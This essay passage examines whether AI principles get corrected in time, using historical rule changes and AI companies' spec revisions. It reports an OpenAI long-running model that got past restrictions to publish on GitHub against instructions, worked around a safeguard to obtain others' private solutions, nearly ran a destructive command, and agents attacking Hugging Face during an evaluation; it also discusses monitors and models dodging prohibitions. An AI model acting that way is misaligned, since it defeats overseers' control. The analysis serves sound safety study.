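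Sandberg's figure is a good reason to doubt that living longer would be enough. The doubts about billions of years matter less here, because a bad principle in force for two centuries could do more harm than people could bear.

### A long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity postpone all irreversible choices until it knows what is worth doing. It would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there, then hold a "long reflection" on what it wants before taking steps such as redesigning human biology. Ord thinks trial and error, the usual way to manage risk, doesn't work when one error could destroy humanity. Estimates of how long the reflection should last range from centuries to a million years.

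Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) objects that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take something close to a world government, one far more intrusive than preventing nuclear war requires. Living under it would also change people, who might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then prolong it forever, making the reflection itself a lock-in.

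Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people could reach the reflection only by first making the choices they were supposed to reflect on. For instance, ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and many people would have to live far longer to see the reflection through. He also thinks anyone who expected a rival to start settling the galaxy early would have reason to go first. There may also be no answer to find, since some good ways of life exclude others. His example is classical and Christian ideals, which people have failed to reconcile in two thousand years.

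*For A Deep Reflection* (2026) defends a shorter version of Ord's long reflection, and reports that Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal. It argues that AI could soon do more thinking in a few years than people could in a thousand. If people had settled other worlds a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and the paper finds no reason to think that people today have stopped making mistakes of that size. But if the AI that helped with the reflection made persuasive mistakes, as Dai feared, the reflection could quickly reach a wrong conclusion. One reader objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against experience, in morality as elsewhere.

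*The Long (Self-)Correction* starts from a different problem, that people are too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy to handle very powerful technology, and often don't realize it. More time wouldn't help unless they also corrected those flaws. This is a good objection to treating years of reflection as progress, though any correction presumably still requires some delay.

So the long reflection makes little sense as a period when the whole world waits. Its critics' objections apply much less to thinking longer about one particular irreversible choice, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

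### Holding some choices to a higher standard

Defenders of gradual exposure can therefore treat reversible and irreversible uses of AI differently. Most uses are reversible. If an AI drafts bad letters for a charity, someone can write better ones. People could list the irreversible uses, such as releasing a powerful model for download, building minds that may be able to suffer, and giving AI systems control of a police force. Instead of learning about these by trial, they could require stronger evidence and independent review before anyone went ahead.

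Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. For example, a law that put AI in charge of the police could lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed it. This would help only if the legislature was still free to refuse, and a government on MacAskill's path to lock-in would use the five years to prevent it from refusing.

A list of irreversible actions also misses changes that build up from ordinary choices. In his post on the long reflection, Hanson points out that many small local choices can add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Nobody would list one person's decision to take an AI companion as irreversible, but if a whole generation grew up preferring AI to other people, no regulator could easily reverse that. For changes like these, people need what would have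 helped the self-torturer, which is to compare each step with a fixed point and set limits in advance.

Delay causes permanent losses too. Around 60 million people die every year, and if AI medicine could save one in a hundred of them, each year of waiting would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. The OECD makes a similar point about environmental policy, where money spent on specialized equipment can be as hard to recover as what the equipment protects. In the two-period example, waiting means giving up the benefit *b* in the first period. When *b* is large, waiting can be the wrong choice even if the action is irreversible.

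This is a reason to treat the items on the list differently. Holding back a promising drug means that existing patients die, while holding back minds built to serve mainly means less convenience and profit. Only a total utilitarian would also count the happiness of the minds that nobody built, and Armstrong feared that people would act on total utilitarianism too soon.

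## Whether principles are corrected in time

People who hold back an irreversible use of AI still have to decide what rule should eventually govern it. If they allow a reversible use that turns out badly, they need a better rule soon. The last premise of the argument for gradual exposure is that they will write a good rule and that it will take effect before the error grows much worse. History gives some idea of how long it takes to write such rules. AI companies have also been revising written principles for about three years, so there is a short record of whether their systems follow the new versions.

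### How people revise a principle

The best-known account of how to revise a moral principle comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgements, such as that slavery is unjust, which they make calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain these judgements and then check what else the principles imply. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they may change either, and they go back and forth until the two fit. Rawls called this fit reflective equilibrium, and a new case can upset it at any time. Someone who believes in the consent principle but recoils from the mind built to sacrifice itself might decide that consent doesn't count if somebody designed the wants behind it. But parents also shape what their children want, so this person would have to explain how upbringing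 differs from design. Peter Singer and other critics object that the judgements people start from may be prejudices, and that making prejudices consistent doesn't make them true.

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, revise principles without agreeing on a theory first. A judge decides one dispute and gives reasons, and later judges must decide similar disputes the same way unless they can point to a difference that matters. In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer generally owed nothing to an injured person who had bought the product from somebody else. In 1852 New York's highest court made an exception for a poison that a dealer had sold under the label of a harmless medicine, since such a mistake was bound to endanger lives. Later judges applied the exception to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In 1916 the court heard the case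 of a man who was thrown from his car when a wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the exception covered anything that would endanger life if carelessly made. Little of the old rule remained after that, though no court had set out to abolish it.

This is close to what defenders of gradual exposure hope for, but it took 64 years and depended on injured people going to court, which people don't do over a phone call they enjoyed. Rawls's method doesn't need a victim, because an imagined case can upset the equilibrium as well as a real one. But it guides an individual's thinking and doesn't produce a rule that anyone else has to follow.

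### Telling a correction from an excuse

Both methods let people change a principle because of a single case, so both are easy to abuse. Suppose an inspector objects to the AI canvasser's weekly calls to lonely donors. The regulator might rule that a gift counts as consensual only if the donor still wants to make it after a month without calls. The charity might propose that anyone who agrees to a friendship has agreed to whatever comes of it. Either change removes the conflict between the principle and the case, but the charity's version removes it by approving what the charity was already doing.

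The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos worked on a similar problem. Scientists can always save a theory from an awkward observation by adding an assumption, so he asked whether the amended theory also predicted anything new. If it didn't, he took the change as a sign that the research was degenerating. A corrected moral principle should likewise decide cases beyond the one that prompted it, sometimes against the people who proposed it. The regulator's version passes this test because it would also apply to a pushy human fundraiser, but the charity's version forbids nothing the charity wanted to do and so fails.

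It also matters whether the change answers the original objection or people have merely got used to the practice, as the fisheries scientists got used to smaller stocks. Changing a principle to fit an existing practice can still be right if the practice is better than the old principle and somebody can explain why by giving a reason the first objectors would have recognized as one.

### Three old rules that technology broke

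For most of history, doctors and families treated a person as dead once breathing and heartbeat had stopped for good. Mechanical ventilation spread after a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, and it could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had been destroyed, so signs of death that had always occurred together no longer did. Two French neurologists, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described such patients in 1959. In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors should declare them dead. Kansas put a version of this into law in 1970 and other states followed with different wording, so a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in another. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a common text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under it, a person is dead if either circulation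 and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped.

The Harvard committee gave two reasons for changing the criteria. Such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and the old criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. Surgeons had carried out the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier, so the second reason looks like adjusting a principle to suit a new practice. Hans Jonas objected on roughly these grounds. He accepted that doctors could turn off the ventilator, but not that they could first treat the body as a corpse and use its organs. However, the new rule also counted patients who had permanently lost consciousness but could still breathe unaided as alive, so surgeons could not take their organs. I would call the change mostly a correction, though people still disagree about it. In 2013 Californian doctors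 declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. Her body went on functioning there until 2018. In 2023 the commission that maintains the model law suspended an attempt to update it because its members could not agree.

British law did not cover embryos outside the body when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, was born in July 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended in July 1984 that research be allowed under licence until 14 days after fertilization. At about that point the first trace of a body axis appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee also admitted that it wanted some precise limit to calm the public. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would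 have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of time. Doctors and scientists ran a voluntary licensing scheme in the meantime, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990.

The twelve-year delay did little damage, partly because nobody could yet keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. The committee had set the limit some way beyond what scientists could do, as people who foresee a failure should. Two research teams came close to it only in 2016, and stopped their experiments because of it. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket objection to research beyond 14 days and advised deciding case by case. That may be a correction, because the research could help to explain miscarriages. But the limit had barely restricted researchers for three decades, and the pressure to move it came when it began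 to get in their way.

Rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, came before any harm. Paul Berg of Stanford made the first such molecules in 1972 and planned to put them into gut bacteria. Colleagues feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The institutes relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experiments went ahead without accidents.

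| Case | New situation | Considered proposal | New rule | From situation to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death | Ventilators, 1952 | Harvard report, 1968 | Model law, 1981 | 29 years |
| Embryo research | First IVF birth, 1978 | Warnock report, 1984 | UK Act, 1990 | 12 years |
| Recombinant DNA | First joined molecules, 1972 | Asilomar meeting, 1975 | US guidelines, 1976 | 4 years |

If AI's reach doubled every four months, it would double twelve times in the four years that even the quickest case took, growing about 4,000-fold. The earlier example of the timing condition allowed two doublings. In the slower cases, most of the delay came after someone had made a sensible proposal, 13 years for brain death and six for embryos, because people still had to be persuaded and some had good reasons for doubt. Better foresight alone would therefore not have saved much time.

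The biologists succeeded because they put off the experiments while they wrote the rules. As far as anyone knows, nobody did the experiments they had asked people to postpone during those 23 months. They were also a small group who mostly knew one another, and many depended on the same funder. The danger they were dealing with was physical, and the organizers of the Asilomar meeting kept the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which probably helped them finish in four days. A consent principle for persuasive AI would be more like the embryo case, in which people disagreed about what was wrong as well as how likely it was to happen.

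These examples include only cases in which somebody eventually wrote a new rule. They leave out principles that people should have revised but never did, so the typical revision time is probably longer than the examples suggest.

### How AI companies revise their principles

AI companies are much quicker than parliaments to revise their principles. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on May 8, 2024. It revised the document five times in 2025 and twice in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's own list of changes. That is about one revision every four months, though eight months passed without one before August 2026. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, 32 months later. It did so partly because Claude struggled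 to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026).

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could act on websites for its user instead of only writing text. On September 12 the company added principles to the Model Spec for systems that act in the world, and its *Model Release Notes* links this change to the ChatGPT Agent release. Under these principles, an agent should do only what the user has agreed to, as a consultant works within a contract. It should also keep side effects small, prefer actions that it can reverse, and tell the user about any that it can't. When models only produced text, a person had to act on a model's mistake before it had consequences. Once agents could act directly, the old principles left out something important, and OpenAI added it eight weeks after the release.

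The next revision, in October 2025, is directly relevant to the lonely donor. It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the AI, even if they see it as a companion. OpenAI put this at the level it calls root, so no instruction in a conversation can override it.

A further revision, in October 2026, addresses people whose wishes change over time. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little, rather than simply placing the order or flatly refusing. More generally, the model may point out that a user could regret something, but it must not treat its own guess about what they would decide as their decision. This is a sensible amendment to the consent principle, but it wouldn't settle the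 case of Bob, because once the AI had converted him, he would say that he wanted the conspiracy theories and had no need to wait.

The same revision loosened a principle for agents, changing the control of side effects from a root principle to one that a user can explicitly set aside. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted this, although an AI model he consulted predicted that it would change little in practice. There is a case for the new version, since people should be free to accept some disruption to their own files in return for speed. An agent still needs explicit and specific permission for a side effect that would harm others beyond what social norms allow. But the user gives that permission, and the people it would harm may never hear of it.

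OpenAI added two stricter root principles at the same time. Its models must accept monitoring, correction and shutdown by people authorized to order them, even when the model is confident that those people are wrong. They must also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. OpenAI says this is so that a model behaves the same way in training, testing and use, and tests measure its real conduct. Both principles would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions the attack as background. If the attack prompted these changes, they came 101 days after OpenAI traced it.

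OpenAI revises the Model Spec so quickly partly because it needs nobody else's agreement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Public complaints, problems found in testing, new policies and new products prompt most revisions. The company compares the process to the way case law settles questions that a constitution's drafters could not foresee. The comparison is partly apt, since the Model Spec contains worked examples that serve as precedents, but a court is independent of the parties, whereas OpenAI rules on cases in which it has a commercial interest. Its eight-week revision was also easy, because hardly anyone thinks that an agent should delete files without asking. On a question that divides people, as embryo research did, a company can wait for them to agree,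 which would be slow, or settle the matter for everyone who uses its product, which could be quick but wrong.

Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors to its revised constitution. These models may well know which instructions are hard to follow. But a model that has learned a mistaken principle could recommend keeping it, for the same reason that an AI that judges consent badly shouldn't handle the resulting complaints.

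### Whether the revision takes effect

A new version of the Model Spec changes nothing until OpenAI trains its models to follow it, whereas a new law formally binds everyone on the day it comes into force. OpenAI usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It says its models fall short because training may lag behind the text or teach the wrong thing by accident, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. This last failure matters most for gradual exposure.

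OpenAI has measured the shortfall with a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible:

| Model | Share of tests in which it complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance improved considerably between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and has since risen for one kind of model and fallen slightly for the other. Part of the early improvement is an artefact of testing old models against rules that OpenAI wrote after building them, though OpenAI thinks this effect is small. The test has only a few examples for each rule, many of them hard cases, so an 87% score doesn't mean that the model breaks a rule in 13% of ordinary conversations. But the score does show that a revision isn't complete when the new version is published. When OpenAI published the October 2026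 version, it said again that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### A long-running model

The best example supporting the argument comes from OpenAI in 2026. The company had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and in the spring it announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then let some staff use the model under monitoring, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened next.

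In one internal test, the long-running model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a method significantly better than the existing ones. It had been told to report results only on Slack, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, got past restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and published the method. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its problem but kept their solutions private, and it tried to obtain them. When a safeguard stopped it, it worked around the safeguard and openly told the user in its comments that it was doing so.

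OpenAI's tests before release had not captured this behaviour. The company withdrew the model from its staff and wrote new tests based on what had happened. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions late in a long task, and trained it to remember them better. The old controls had examined one action at a time. In the cases OpenAI describes, each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved, as with the self-torturer's dial. So the company built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user. It also gave users an easier way to see what the model had done.

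OpenAI then replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It restored access for a limited group of staff, and by July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no successful serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

This is nearly what defenders of gradual exposure predict. Few people were using the model, so the harm was small. The developers noticed the failures, stopped, drew a general lesson and tested the correction before continuing. The corrected rule applied to sequences of actions rather than single actions, so it covered more than the particular things the model had done.

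OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but it could not undo one part of the damage, because other contestants had already seen the secret method and used it. Six successive records cite it, including one set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model. Nobody minded, because the secret was a better way to train a small language model. If the secret had been dangerous, closing the page quickly would have made no difference.

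Another reason for caution is that the only account comes from OpenAI, which has long argued that releasing models in stages makes them safer. Its replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly, and the model might not have misbehaved in the same way each time, so chance may explain part of the improvement. One failure that OpenAI called minor was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no harm only because the computer failed to run it in time. NASA similarly judged its damaged seals by whether the shuttle had returned.

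The failures were also easy to recognize, because the model broke explicit instructions and sometimes announced that it was doing so. People didn't have to decide whether a moral principle was wrong. OpenAI published this account on the same day it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face a week earlier, in a different evaluation. The account doesn't mention the attack. The new safeguards may not have covered those agents, but a correction protects people only where they have applied it.

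### Looking for failures in advance

Finding a failure before it happens saves the time it would take to notice it. In 2025, Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues looked for such failures in written principles in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They used a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations to generate over 300,000 requests in which a model can't fully respect two values at once. One example is a request for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, where business success conflicts with fairness. They gave the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how much the answers differed.

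The researchers reasoned that when models trained on the same written principles give very different answers, the principles probably contradict each other or leave the matter open. More than 70,000 requests produced serious disagreement. The requests on which five OpenAI models disagreed most were 5 to 13 times as likely as the others to make all five break the Model Spec. The researchers read these cases and found direct conflicts, for example between assuming that users mean well and refusing help that could be dangerous. Three AI models that judged whether answers complied agreed only moderately, which suggests that some of the text has no clear meaning.

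This method quickly does what a court does over decades, and nobody has to be hurt first. But it relies on disagreement between models, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make, and models that learned from much the same text probably share a lot of mistakes. The requests are also ones that a user could type today, and none gives an AI an option that no AI has yet had. They would therefore be unlikely to include the case of a mind built to consent unless somebody thought of it and added it.

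Another method looks for problems in a model before its release by simulating how people will use it. OpenAI says its version can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's scale, a failure that rare would still happen thousands of times a week.

How people use the cases they find also matters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several considerations support, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do when considerations conflict. Easy precedents give a common-law judge little guidance for the same reason. The requests that divided the twelve models would be a good place to look for harder examples.

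### Patches and what lies next to them

Suppose the regulator does something simpler than rewriting the principle and just bans weekly calls to lonely donors. If the canvasser is an optimizer, it moves to its next-best option, which may be to call them every ten days. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. The ban costs the canvasser almost nothing, and for the same reason it does the donors almost no good:

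| Method | Money raised | Worth to donors |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly friendly calls (banned) | 105.0 | −20 |
| Friendly calls every ten days | 104.8 | −19 |
| Daily friendly messages | 104.5 | −19 |
| Well-argued calls without befriending | 100.0 | 5 |

With ten such methods ahead of the well-argued calls, and five months to notice and ban each one, the regulator would need more than four years to get back to where the campaign began, even if the canvasser found no new methods in the meantime. Each round is also likely to take longer than the last, because the regulator bans the most noticeable methods first.

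The objection is strongest against a system that searches hard for the highest score. Carlsmith argued that a model that chooses for other reasons and uses principles as a filter has less reason to look for ways around each prohibition. OpenAI also found that when its long-running model did better on tests taken from past incidents, it behaved more safely in real use, so training against particular failures carried over to some extent. Its October 2026 revision includes an instruction not to get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. This helps to the degree that the model understands and cares what a prohibition is for. A trained system may also resist correction, because people are trying to change the aims it would act on.

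A better correction changes what the canvasser aims at. If the charity counted only gifts that donors still endorsed after a month without contact, all the befriending methods would rank lower, including ones nobody had thought of yet. To write that rule, the regulator would need to understand why the weekly calls were wrong, which takes longer than banning them. The regulator can combine the two, as the biologists did, with a crude ban first to gain time and a considered rule afterwards. In practice, the crude ban often removes the pressure to write the considered rule.
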